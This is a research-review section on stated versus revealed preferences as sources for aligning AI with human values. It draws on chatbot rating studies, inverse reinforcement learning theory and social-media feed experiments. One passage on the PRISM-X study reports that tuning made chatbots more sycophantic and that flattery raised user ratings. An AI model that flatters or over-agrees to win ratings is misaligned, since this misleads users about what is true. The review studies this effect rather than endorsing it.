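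**People want to look good.** When someone claims a value to impress whoever is asking, the statement is usually what misrepresents their values. Bostyn and colleagues mention this as one possible reason for their results. But people also act for an audience, so a polite act in public can be as misleading as a polite answer. An experimenter stayed in the room with the mice, and a hotel clerk may have served LaPiere's friends to avoid a scene.

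FeldmanHall and colleagues looked for this effect by asking participants whether they had felt watched. Participants' answers were not significantly related to how much money they kept, but only 15 people answered, so the test could have missed quite a large effect.

**People lack insight into themselves.** Of 88 people whom FeldmanHall and colleagues surveyed, 74% expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real, but participants kept more. The people surveyed were predicting what others would do, but people can mispredict their own behavior in the same way. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) points to the "hot–cold empathy gap", in which calm people misjudge how strong feelings will affect their choices.

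When people act differently from how they said they would, their statements are poor predictions of behavior. The statements are also a poor record of values if people are wrong about what they care about. For example, a parent may sincerely say that curiosity matters most and never notice that she praises only good marks. But someone who wrongly predicts "I would pay to stop the shocks" may still believe that paying is right. Researchers should therefore ask separately what people would do and what they think they should do.

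Making a situation real can change what people think is right, as well as what they do. Gold and colleagues asked people whether someone in a small game show should press a button that would harm one person to spare others. Staging the game instead of describing it reversed the effect of the decision-maker's role in the game on people's judgments.

**Temptation got in the way.** In this case, what a person did is often a poor record of what they value. A tired parent who hands her son the tablet to get some peace may regret it an hour later and wish she had sat down with him. Her choice shows what she wanted at that moment, while her regret is evidence that she does value time with him. But if she never sits down with him, even on easy days, it becomes more likely that she only likes the idea of being that kind of parent.

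People sometimes can't act on a value, or find it too difficult. A parent who works nights may want to spend every evening exploring astronomy with her son but can't, so she sets a screen-time rule instead. The rule reflects her schedule more than her values, and a model trained only on her behaviour would wrongly infer that she prefers rules.

People's choices are more informative when they could afford the cost. Someone who would give up £1 but not £20 to spare a stranger pain values the stranger's welfare to a limited extent. Asked in a survey whether it is important to spare others pain, that person would give the same "yes" as someone who would give up everything. Choices are therefore better evidence of how much people value something relative to other things, although survey answers may still be better for finding out which values they have.

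## Does what people say they want from AI match what they reward?

PRISM allows the same comparison of words and actions for chatbots, because its participants said which attributes mattered to them before they rated any replies. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the dataset to ask whether people who call an attribute important also reward it more.

One analysis covered 29,347 opening replies from 21 models, rated by 1,396 participants. When a person rated different models' replies to the same message, their highest and lowest ratings typically differed by 52 points out of 100.

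The survey covered seven attributes of replies that participants also judged later: factuality, helpfulness, good writing, safety, creativity, openness to several viewpoints and fit with the person's own values. On average, people rated the importance of helpfulness at 90 out of 100, factuality at 89 and good writing at 87. Scores this high barely distinguish one person from another, so Chen and colleagues mostly used relative priorities, which measure how far above or below their own average someone rated an attribute.

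### What earned a higher rating

The researchers computed 12 features from the text of each reply. Seven were meant to stand for the seven attributes, and the other five covered things that participants had not been asked about, including length, lists and refusals. In simplified form, their model is

$$\text{rating}=a+\sum_k(\beta_k+\gamma_k P_k)\,x_k+\text{model}+\text{position}+\text{error}$$

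Here a is a baseline for the conversation, and x_k is how much of feature k the reply has compared with the other replies to the same message. β_k is how many points one standard deviation of the feature adds for a typical person. P_k is the person's relative priority for the matching attribute, and γ_k is how many more points the feature adds when that priority is higher. Features without a matching attribute have no γ.

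| Feature of the reply | Change in rating for one standard deviation more |
|---|---|
| Length | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the message | +3.69 |
| Refusals and phrases like "as an AI" | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | +1.93 |
| Coherence | +1.58 |
| Phrases urging caution | +0.05 |

Reply length had the largest effect, although nobody had asked participants what length they preferred. It mattered more when the message was long or the topic controversial.

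People who reward length may have good reason to. The models were told to stay under 50 words, and an output limit cut off 13% of the replies mid-sentence, so an extra sentence could easily have contained something useful. Participants also judged longer replies more factual and informative. The result may not apply to today's chatbots, whose answers can run to many paragraphs.

### Three ways to measure the same attribute

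To test whether priorities match ratings, researchers need to know how factual or creative each reply is. Chen and colleagues tried three measures of such attributes. The last column of the table shows the average γ across the seven attributes when all three measures are in the same model.

| Measure | How it works for factuality | Average γ |
|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | Counts numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
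| Fitted combination | Weights all 12 features by how well they predict which replies people find factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | Averages how factual other participants found the replies of the model that wrote this one | 0.85 |

When attributes were measured with text proxies, stated priorities made no difference on average. When they were measured by other people's perceptions, someone who placed an attribute one standard deviation higher among their priorities gave 0.85 more points for each standard deviation of that attribute. The fitted combination fell in between, but its result was not robust, because repeating the whole procedure on resampled participants gave a plausible range of −0.10 to 0.56.

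The text proxies probably failed because they don't capture what readers notice. Counting capitalised words can't distinguish a true claim from a false one, and the count was almost unrelated to how factual participants found a reply. The fitted combinations used the same features and predicted people's perceptions only weakly. Other people's perceptions can reflect anything a reader notices, and averaging many of them removes a lot of noise.

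An average like this could just reflect how good the models were overall, because models that scored well on one attribute usually scored well on the others. But when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average γ fell from 0.93 (in a statistical model with perceptions alone) to −0.06. People who prioritised safety, for example, gave more credit specifically to models that others found safe.

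The effect is still small next to the 5.56 points for length. It was weakest, at 0.17 with a standard error of 0.29, for the attribute closest to this report's subject, whether a reply reflects "my values or cultural perspectives". That makes sense, because a model that reflects other participants' values may not reflect a given participant's. Averaging other people's impressions is a reasonable way to measure good writing, but a poor way to measure agreement with one person's morals.

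### Asking for shorter answers

After each conversation, participants could write feedback in their own words. Chen and colleagues searched this feedback for requests about length and found that 7% of participants had asked at least once for shorter replies and 24% for longer ones.

These requests predicted ratings. People who asked for shorter replies in their other conversations favored long replies less in their ratings, and people who asked for longer replies favored them more. The link held when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations, so it doesn't depend on people explaining a rating they had just given. Most of the evidence probably comes from people who wanted longer replies, because there were many more of them. The search also found only about a fifth of the requests a human reader would have found.

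Participants' relative priorities for the seven attributes didn't detectably predict how much they rewarded length. A parent who says she wants "helpful" replies could mean a full explanation or two lines she can read while cooking. If she writes that a reply is "too long", a developer knows she wants the shorter kind.

Participants' stated reasons for choosing a reply were less informative about such features. Someone who said they chose a reply because it was factual had usually also rated it as factual, but the stated reasons were only weakly related to anything the researchers had measured in the text. These reasons describe how a reply seemed to the person, but not what made it seem that way.

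### Four explanations for the gap

Chen and colleagues set out four explanations for a weak link between priorities and ratings, and more than one may be true.

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| People lack insight into what they reward | The link stays weak even with good measures of the attributes and of each person's habits | The link became stronger with people's perceptions, but each person's habits were too hard to measure for a full test |
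| The measure doesn't match what people mean | The link grows as the measure gets closer to people's perceptions | It grew from 0.00 to 0.85 |
| Averaging, or a general impression of quality, creates the link | The link disappears without general quality | It shrank to 0.29 but didn't disappear |
| What people want depends on the request | The same feature earns different credit in different conversations | It did, especially length |

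The second explanation has the most support, though the results can't fully separate it from the third. Perceptions were the measure closest to what people meant, but also the only measure averaged over many people. Participants also judged these attributes only for the reply they liked best, so the averages leave out their views of the replies they rejected.

### How much does it help to know the person?

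People differ in what they reward. If the weight people give to length follows a bell curve, Chen and colleagues' estimates imply that about 9% of participants prefer shorter replies. But the researchers couldn't tell which participants these were, because a median of six conversations per person was too few to estimate individual habits reliably. When they split each person's conversations into random halves and estimated the person's habits from each half, the two sets of estimates were almost unrelated.

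Personal information hardly improved predictions. A model trained on everyone's ratings correctly predicted which of two replies a person would rate higher 65.8% of the time. Adding the person's written feedback from other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points, or about one extra correct prediction in 770. No other kind of personal information helped more. The importance scores did not detectably improve predictions, and demographic information made them worse.

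Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one that used no personal information added 1.11 points. A developer with this much data would do better to improve the shared model first. Longer histories might change that. Even then, some errors will remain, because people sometimes give the same reply different scores.

PRISM-X tested personalisation on 530 returning PRISM participants. They talked to an untuned model, one tuned on everybody's PRISM ratings, one tuned with a profile of each person's ratings, and one given a description of the person in its instructions. Kirk and colleagues report that participants rated both tuned models above the untuned one, by 4.3 points out of 100 for the model tuned on everybody's ratings and 5.8 points for the personally tuned model. The personal profile therefore added about 1.5 points.

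The written descriptions did worse. Those based only on demographics led to an average rating of 52. Those that also summarised the person's stated wishes and past conversations led to 59, roughly the same as the untuned model. Kirk and colleagues caution that they used small models and simple instructions, and that larger models would probably make better use of the descriptions.

Participants don't seem to have changed their minds enough to explain why the descriptions helped so little. When they saw what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still represented their preferences. Almost half edited it when given the chance, but most of the edits were small.

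### Length and flattery in PRISM-X

Participants in PRISM-X also favoured longer replies. Each additional 100 characters in an opening reply raised the odds that a participant would pick it by 57%. The two tuned models wrote about 355 characters on average, compared with 306 for the untuned model and 262 for the one with a written description. When Kirk and colleagues accounted for length, the model tuned on everybody's ratings lost much of its advantage, but the personally tuned model kept a clear lead.

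A language model also scored the replies for other traits on a scale from 1 to 10. Among conversations of equal length, ratings were 4.9 points higher for each additional point for specific, tailored content, and 2.2 points higher for each additional point for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. Tuning had made the models more specific but also more sycophantic. Few people would say they want flattery from an AI, so a developer who had read only their stated wishes would not have expected sycophancy to go with higher ratings.

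Participants' ratings and hypothetical payments agreed on the best model 72% of the time. But the model they addressed first, or wrote to most, matched the favourite they reported only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Someone may write more to a chatbot because they enjoy it, or because it still hasn't answered the question.

### Taste in fiction

In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in creative writing. Sixty readers answered 34 questions, including ones about their reading habits and tastes, then chose one passage from each of 100 pairs of short passages. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the remaining ten with 76% accuracy. The best method based on the questionnaire reached about 62%.

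The real gap is probably much smaller. The researchers tested each personal model after each of ten rounds of training and kept the best result, although each test had only about ten choices. Someone who answered by tossing a coin and kept the best of ten such tests would score 74% on average. Successive rounds give similar results, so picking the best one inflates the scores less than that, but the effect could still be large. A simpler personal model, for which the researchers didn't pick the best round, also reached 62%.

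The questionnaire may have asked about the wrong things too. It asked how important a gripping plot was, but plot is hard to judge in a 150-word passage. Chung and colleagues list an incomplete questionnaire as one possible reason for the poor predictions, along with too few readers and real contradictions between what people say they want and what they choose.

### Written instructions or past choices?

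People can tell an AI agent what they want or let it learn from examples. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two methods in an experiment with 267 US adults, who chose between lotteries with different chances of winning money.

Each participant made 13 choices. With those choices still in view, they wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. They then made 13 new, similar choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 predicted once from the instructions and once from the earlier choices. Real money depended on the results, so participants had a reason to write good instructions.

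| What the AI received | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

The three-point difference is less than half a question out of 13, but the choices improved on the 65% baseline by nine points, while the instructions improved on it by only six. Two earlier choices were enough to match the instructions if they were informative, but not if they were easy choices in which one lottery was clearly better.

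The last row suggests that the problem was mostly how participants wrote their instructions, since text could convey nearly as much as their choices did. Participants wrote an average of 239 characters, while the AI wrote 1,546. When Ellis and Huang repeated the test with GPT-5.4, its instructions did no better than people's own, so an AI-written summary isn't always an improvement.

Using people's choices helped most for those whose decisions departed from standard economic theory. Such a person might prefer a certain $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefer a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so the theory predicts the same preference in both. This pattern is related to the Allais paradox. For participants who never showed such patterns, the two methods did about equally well. For those who showed four such patterns,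 the advantage of using choices was about six points larger. Their preferences may have been too complicated to explain in a few sentences.

People were poor judges of which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the agent that better predicted their choices, which is not reliably better than chance. Choices worked better for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, so using one method for everyone would also fail many people.

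These results only partly carry over to moral values. A parent weighing discipline against curiosity probably finds it at least as hard to put preferences into words as someone weighing two lotteries. But the lotteries had exact amounts and probabilities, and the new choices closely resembled the old ones. A chatbot that saw the parent make two choices about homework would learn little about whether that parent wants it to keep a teenager's secret.

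The experiment also treats the person's next choice as the right answer. That is reasonable for a lottery, but Ellis and Huang acknowledge that it may be unclear what people truly prefer when they give in to temptation or want to look good.

### Do people lack insight, or did researchers measure the wrong thing?

When stated priorities fail to predict ratings, people may still know what they want, and a study of ordinary choices gives some reason to think so. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent or between films. Each option had scores on nine attributes, such as size or traffic noise for the homes. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers compared these reports with the weights that best explained their choices.

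The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. Decision scientists who read a description of the home studies had predicted 0.44. Observers who saw the same choices, and could earn money for accuracy, were worse at working out the weights than the people who had made the choices. Participants therefore seemed to know something about their own decisions that an observer could not infer.

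Morris and colleagues made insight easy by telling people in advance to notice how they chose, asking only about attributes that had been on the screen, and asking right after the choices. In PRISM, people scored general attributes before seeing any reply, and no reply was labeled with how factual it was. The contrast suggests that much of the gap in PRISM comes from how it was measured. It doesn't prove this, because chatbot replies are also harder to judge than a list of nine scores.

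Some apparent evidence that people lack insight into what they reward is missing data. A person who rewards long replies hasn't contradicted anything they said if nobody asked about length. To show a lack of insight, researchers would have to ask people how much length matters, then offer them a short and a long reply with the same content. If people who say that length doesn't matter keep picking the longer one, they are wrong about what they reward. Researchers could test accuracy in the same way, using two replies of equal length, one with an error. They would also need to ask whether people noticed the error, because people can't deliberately penalise an error they missed. Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which researchers vary attributes and concrete features separately.

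The two conclusions lead to different questionnaires. If the measurement is at fault, developers should ask about behaviour that people can recognise in a reply. "Should the chatbot ask about your son before it gives advice, even if that takes longer?" is a better question than "How important is helpfulness?", because it specifies a behaviour and its drawback. Independent raters, rather than a word count, should then determine whether each reply shows that behaviour.

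If people lack insight into their own preferences, wording the questionnaire more clearly won't be enough. It should also include a few sample choices, especially difficult ones, since easy choices revealed little even about lotteries. Developers can then describe the pattern they see, such as a preference for longer replies, and ask whether the person wants the chatbot to follow it.

Asking both kinds of question would add only a few minutes, and people would probably accept it. In PRISM-X, participants rated the acceptability of personalisation based on their explicit answers and ratings at 74 out of 100, compared with 52 for methods that infer what they want without asking.

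## Should models learn from what people say or from what they do?

When a parent's answers conflict with their choices, a developer has to decide which to train a model on. Most value data consists of answers, partly because they are cheap to collect. Researchers can also collect enacted values, the ones that guide people's actual choices, but every method leaves something out. The examples in the table are invented.

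| Method | What researchers might record about a parent | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Choice with real stakes | Whether she spends part of her study payment on an hour with a tutor who follows her son's interests | Most of life, because each choice costs money to stage |
| Choice history | Which of a chatbot's suggestions she followed over a month | Options she never had |
| Platform behaviour | Which parenting posts she opens, shares or argues with | Posts the platform never showed her |
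| Interview about a past decision | What she noticed the last time she took the tablet away | Whatever she has forgotten or would rather not mention |
| Inference from behaviour | A set of values that would explain her choices | How often, and in what way, she acts against her values |

Social media companies rely heavily on behaviour. In April 2023, for example, Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a post or linger on it for two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). To learn people's values from a log of clicks and replies, someone still has to work out what each person wanted.

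### Working backwards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for learning from what people do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose a reward function, a rule that scores each action in each situation, and the algorithm searches for behaviour with a high total score. In IRL, researchers start with a person's behaviour and search for a reward function that would explain it. A model that has learned the reward function can then act in new situations and, unlike a model that only copies behaviour, can do better than the person it learned from.

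The search needs an assumption about how people choose, since nobody always picks the best option. The most common one is Boltzmann rationality, which Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe and criticise:

$$P(c)=\frac{e^{\beta U(c)}}{\sum_{c'}e^{\beta U(c')}}$$

Here U(c) is the value the person can expect from option c, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, choices are random, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the usual way of training reward models already assumes that people choose between replies this way.

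Suppose a man says he wants to quit smoking but buys cigarettes on nine mornings out of ten. With β = 1, the best-fitting value of buying is 2.2 points (the natural logarithm of 9) higher than that of not buying. On this reading, he wants to smoke and made a mistake on the one morning he didn't buy cigarettes, although he would say the nine purchases were the mistakes.

Other combinations of values and errors fit his purchases equally well.

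| What he values | How he turns his values into action |
|---|---|
| Smoking | He does what he values, with an occasional slip |
| His health | A craving usually overrides his plans |
| Neither | He buys cigarettes out of habit |
| Not smoking | He nearly always does the opposite of what he values |

Most people who know him would blame the craving, but they would be relying on more than his purchases. Adding his statement to the data doesn't settle whether he values smoking either, because talking is also behaviour. To please his wife, a man who values smoking might say he wants to quit, and a reward function can include pleasing her.

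### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that the smoker's case is not special. They describe a person as a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, π, and it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An explanation fits if p(R) = π. Their theorem is that for every pattern of behaviour π and every reward function R, there is a planner p for which

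$$p(R)=\pi$$

The proof takes one line. Choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π.

More data wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. This ambiguity is worse than the others in IRL because the reward function could be anything at all. Doubling every reward, by contrast, doesn't change which action is best. Using an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an AI system can't even play it safe, because whatever it does, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half as large as the worst possible one.

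The simplest explanation of the man's behaviour may not be the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Three strange explanations are very short, because a program can build them directly from the behaviour: the man values nothing and just acts this way, he values exactly what he does, or he values the reverse and always fails. A sensible explanation also has to specify when he has cravings and how far they distort his choices. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that these details make it longer, citing as evidence that biases vary between people and products, and that people disagree about what counts as rational.

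Simplicity also can't distinguish a reward function from its exact opposite. If researchers reverse the sign of every reward and also reverse the planner, so that it treats good as bad, the behaviour stays the same and the program is hardly any longer. An AI system that chose the wrong explanation would help the smoker ruin his health.

### What extra assumptions buy

It may still be possible to know what the smoker wants. People judge each other's mistakes every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions because they include beliefs about what counts as acting reasonably.

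Some researchers have built models of particular human errors into IRL. Owain Evans and colleagues, for instance, inferred people's preferences together with their tendency to give too much weight to the near future. In a simple version of such a model, something D days away counts for 1/(1 + D) of its full size. Suppose a pack of cigarettes gives the man pleasure worth 4 on the day he gets it and harm worth 10 three days later. On that day, the harm counts for only 10/4 = 2.5, so he buys the pack. Ten days earlier, the pleasure counts for 4/11 = 0.36 and the harm for 10/14 = 0.71, so he would refuse to order a pack for that day.

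A man who simply values smoking would place the order, so researchers who assume this kind of impatience can tell the two men apart by offering them choices in advance. But they have already decided, on grounds other than the purchases, that the harm should count at its full size and that discounting it is an error.

Tan and colleagues suggest a broader assumption, resource rationality, that people make good use of limited time and attention. A habit then makes sense as a way to avoid planning every morning, and decisions made after longer thought count as better evidence of what people value. If the man spent a week choosing a clinic and two seconds buying each pack, the choice of clinic would count for more. Tan and colleagues think this assumption may avoid the problem with simplicity, because it limits which errors researchers have to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann had already doubted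 ideas of this kind, saying that they seem extremely difficult to apply and assume that human goals roughly match what evolution selected for. Addiction looks like a hard case for resource rationality, since a craving isn't obviously a good way to save effort.

Another option is to find out how the person decides. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that her hand is probably better. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means he will win. Her call fits either of these opposite aims, but someone who knew whether she based it on the cards or on Bob's confidence could tell which aim she had.

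### Do values cards reach enacted values?

A values card lists what someone pays attention to when choosing, so it could provide the kind of evidence that would help with Alice. Klingefjord and colleagues claim that the cards capture the values people live by. They argue that people learn what to pay attention to when living by a value "only by enacting a value regularly", which should make it harder for someone to claim a value because of a rousing speech or social pressure.

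The idea is plausible for skilled work. An experienced nurse knows which small signs show that a patient is frightened, while someone who admires nurses might say only that compassion matters. If the same holds in ordinary moral life, a detailed card would be good evidence of how a person acts.

But people can also learn such details from books, films or friends. The interview lets participants who can't recall living by the value describe someone they admire instead. GPT-4 then drafts the card, and can write a convincing list for a value the participant has never practised. In the one interview that Klingefjord and colleagues published in full, the only past decision the woman recounted went against her card.

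The study measured endorsement by asking people whether they felt that their values expressed what they cared about. It didn't compare anyone's card with their behaviour. People also approved cards drafted from other people's interviews, so their approval can't show that they knew the contents from experience. Klingefjord and colleagues describe such values only as "somewhat more difficult to fabricate".

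Researchers could directly test whether the level of detail on a card shows that its owner lives by the value described. They could ask 200 parents to make two cards each, one for a value they try to live by at home and one for a value they admire but rarely practise. Judges would then read the cards and guess which kind each one was. If they couldn't tell them apart, the level of detail would be poor evidence that a card's owner lives by the value.

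The second half of the test would measure behaviour. For a month, the parents and their partners would answer short questions on their phones about what happened on homework evenings. The partners wouldn't see the cards. Judges would then read each parent's record alongside two cards, the parent's own practised card and a stranger's, and pick the one that fits better. Guessing would be right half the time, so a 60% success rate across 200 parents would be hard to attribute to chance.

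Researchers should also check whether the card predicts behaviour better than a one-word value such as "curiosity" does. If it doesn't, the interview may still help explain people's views, but it hasn't brought developers closer to enacted values. Researchers should interview some of the parents only after the month ends, in case talking about a value makes people act on it more.

### What happens when software learns from behaviour

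Social media feeds can show what a system learns when it treats behaviour as a sign of what people want. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected two sets of posts for each of 806 Twitter users: the top ten that the platform's engagement-based algorithm would have shown them, and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The users saw both sets in mixed order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

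Overall, they rated the posts the algorithm chose slightly higher than the newest posts, by 0.06 standard deviations. They rated the political posts it chose lower, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those posts expressed much more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Yet experiments inside Twitter had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it.

Learning from engagement therefore failed on politics, where people react strongly to things they dislike, but not on every topic. The study also compared two feeds rather than people's answers with their own clicks, so some of the gap could come from errors in the algorithm's predictions of what each user would engage with.

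In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) and had a language model label which of 19 basic values each post expressed. The values in posts from accounts that people followed correlated moderately with their stated values (0.30 on average), while the values that the algorithm amplified correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The table breaks down the later stages by party.

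| Correlation with people's stated values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Values in posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Values in posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values the algorithm amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

Following an account, liking a post and reposting it all fit people's stated values fairly well, but replying doesn't, because people often reply to argue. Records of what people do therefore differ greatly in quality, and if a developer pools them, the result will depend on how much weight each kind gets.

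Replies may strongly influence which posts X shows people. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement that Epstein and colleagues recorded, but the researchers note that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. At that weight, replies would supply about two-thirds of the total weighted engagement if every other action counted as much as a like. Someone who argues with posts they hate would then lead the algorithm to show them more of those posts.

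Epstein and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested this explanation causally. Their figures for likes, reposts and replies come from 961 actions by 149 people, so the small correlations for replies are uncertain. They also pooled many people's feeds to estimate how much each value was amplified, so the results don't show that the algorithm works against any particular person's values.

### More engagement, less benefit

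Theoretical models help explain how a company can fail its users even if it wants to serve them. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) models a platform that tries to maximise how much users benefit but can observe only their engagement. The users have inconsistent preferences, so what they choose in the moment can differ from what they want. In this model, users can have long sessions that do them very little good, and a platform can raise engagement steadily until users suddenly quit altogether.

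In the paper's model, more engagement can be a good or bad sign, depending on how the content changes. A recipe app might gain ten minutes a day by adding better recipes or by adding videos that people find hard to stop watching. The extra time looks the same in the data, but only the better recipes leave people better off, so the platform needs some evidence besides engagement.

Users can try to provide that evidence by changing their behaviour. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses how hard this is, using a model in which a person's reflective side decides whether to start on an item and their impulsive side decides how long to continue. One example is a listener who wants calm music while working and uses a service that automatically plays more songs.

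Suppose the listener plays ten songs after starting with a lively one, but only four after starting with a calm one. If f is the chance that the listener accepts a lively suggestion, and they always accept calm ones, lively music brings the service less listening only when

$$10f<4$$

The listener has to refuse lively music more than 60% of the time before the service gains by suggesting calm music. Saying "I want calm music" once would be much easier, but a service that learns only from behaviour ignores such requests. People who struggle with self-control therefore need the most of it to get the suggestions they want.

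### Recommending what people would like to want

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) compared recommending news articles that people actually want to read with recommending ones they would ideally want to read. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 articles, and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train models to predict each kind of preference from a person's reactions to other articles. Another 6,488 people each received one recommended article. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the two models picked different articles.

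| Outcome | Article they actually wanted | Article they ideally wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed it (out of 7) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it (out of 7) | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt their time was well spent (out of 7) | 3.87 | 4.26 |

People who received the ideal recommendation said they would pay 19% more for the service. Their recommended article was more likely to offer personal finance tips and less likely to reveal a celebrity paternity scandal.

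These results favour ideal preferences only for someone who already cares more about feeling better off than about enjoyment. A defender of choices could cite the 52% as evidence that people wanted the scandal. The outcomes on which ideal preferences did better were also self-reported, including the price, which nobody had to pay. Someone who thinks they ought to read about pensions may also think they ought to feel better afterwards. A stronger test would follow people for months to see whether they saved more money or stayed with a service they could easily leave.

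Stated preferences also have problems. Milli and colleagues re-ranked posts for each Twitter user by whether that user had said they wanted to see such posts. The new feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost entirely because it contained fewer posts from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

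In this case, people's answers reflected a bias that they seemed happy to endorse. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without such hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side. Favouring those posts was the researchers' own value judgment, which participants hadn't asked for. The work was exploratory and had only about 20 posts per person to choose from. A platform with thousands of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome.

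### Which record should count?

Developers can learn from these experiments what training on each record leads to, but not which result is better. There are at least four positions on that question, and the smoker is a useful case for comparing them. Suppose he told a chatbot in January that he wants to quit, and one night in March he asks it where he can still buy cigarettes.

One view is that models should learn from people's choices, because choices show how much people value one thing relative to another and can reflect knowledge that people can't put into words. A parent who praises curiosity in surveys but keeps choosing firm rules may understand her son better than her survey answers suggest. Relying on choices also protects people from experts who think they know better. On this view, the chatbot should tell the man where the shop is.

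The argument for learning from what people do is strongest when people know their options, have time to think and can afford to choose freely. It is weak when people are addicted, or when a company decides what they see in a feed. As Armstrong and Mindermann point out, failing to reach a goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

**Considered statements show what people endorse.** People can say that they reject their own conduct, which a purchase log can't record. Their statements can also cover situations they have never faced, and others can question what they say. When the man says he wants to quit, he is asking for help, while his purchases are just data for a stranger to interpret. The chatbot should at least remind him of what he said in January.

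When people can weigh competing goals, the preferences they state may include enjoyment as well as high ideals. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) asked 20 young Americans to design a news feed for an invented person. Participants favoured trustworthy and diverse content, but balanced it with posts the person would find relevant and fun. The study was small, and the researchers excluded people whose words and behaviour matched.

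Developers can also use stated values. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled the values in people's own Twitter feeds, and the researchers re-ranked the posts by a value that mattered to the user. People recognised the re-ranked feeds more often than chance would predict. But most experiments with stated preferences, including the one by Milli and colleagues, use quick answers about single posts. The best argument for learning from statements concerns what people say after thinking, which these studies hardly test.

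**Records of what people say and what they do are both poor proxies for their reasons and standards.** Tan and colleagues argue that developers need to know why someone prefers an option to predict what that person would endorse in a new situation. They propose modelling a decision in three stages. The parent first evaluates each homework reply by several values, such as curiosity and discipline, then weighs these judgments against each other if she can, and finally decides. Sometimes she can't say that either reply is better or that they are equally good, and a single score would hide this.

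Tan and colleagues accept that a score may be good enough for narrow tasks such as buying groceries. They want a general assistant to be aligned with the standards of its role, which everyone affected should negotiate and agree on. A good assistant might tell the man where the shop is, mention that he had wanted to quit, and leave the decision to him. It would owe him honest information about smoking, regardless of his preferences.

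This position explains why some of an assistant's duties don't depend on the user's wishes. If the parent asked for help humiliating her son, neither her words nor her past behaviour would make that acceptable. But developers would still have to find out which standards people agree on, either by asking them or by watching how they treat good and bad assistants, so they would again have to choose between words and actions.

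**An idealised self should decide.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, proposed that AI should follow what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This is appealing because it discounts both actions driven by craving and statements based on false beliefs or social pressure. On this view, if the man would be glad to have quit once he understood the risks and was free of the addiction, the chatbot should help him quit.

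Nobody can observe this ideal self, so someone has to construct it from the man's actual words and behaviour. That requires the same kind of assumptions about his mistakes as IRL does. Klingefjord and colleagues object that the approach treats people as black boxes, and that it is unclear how an AI system should apply it. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that the machine that best satisfies an irrational person's preferences would no longer let that person decide.

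### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as a mistake. When a man who says he wants to quit smoking buys cigarettes, people who trust choices treat his statement as less reliable than the purchase, while people who trust statements treat the purchase as a lapse. It would help to know whether he avoids the shop when he can, or whether former smokers like him are glad they quit. But someone still has to decide whether his preference when he bought the cigarettes or his later regret better represents what he wants.

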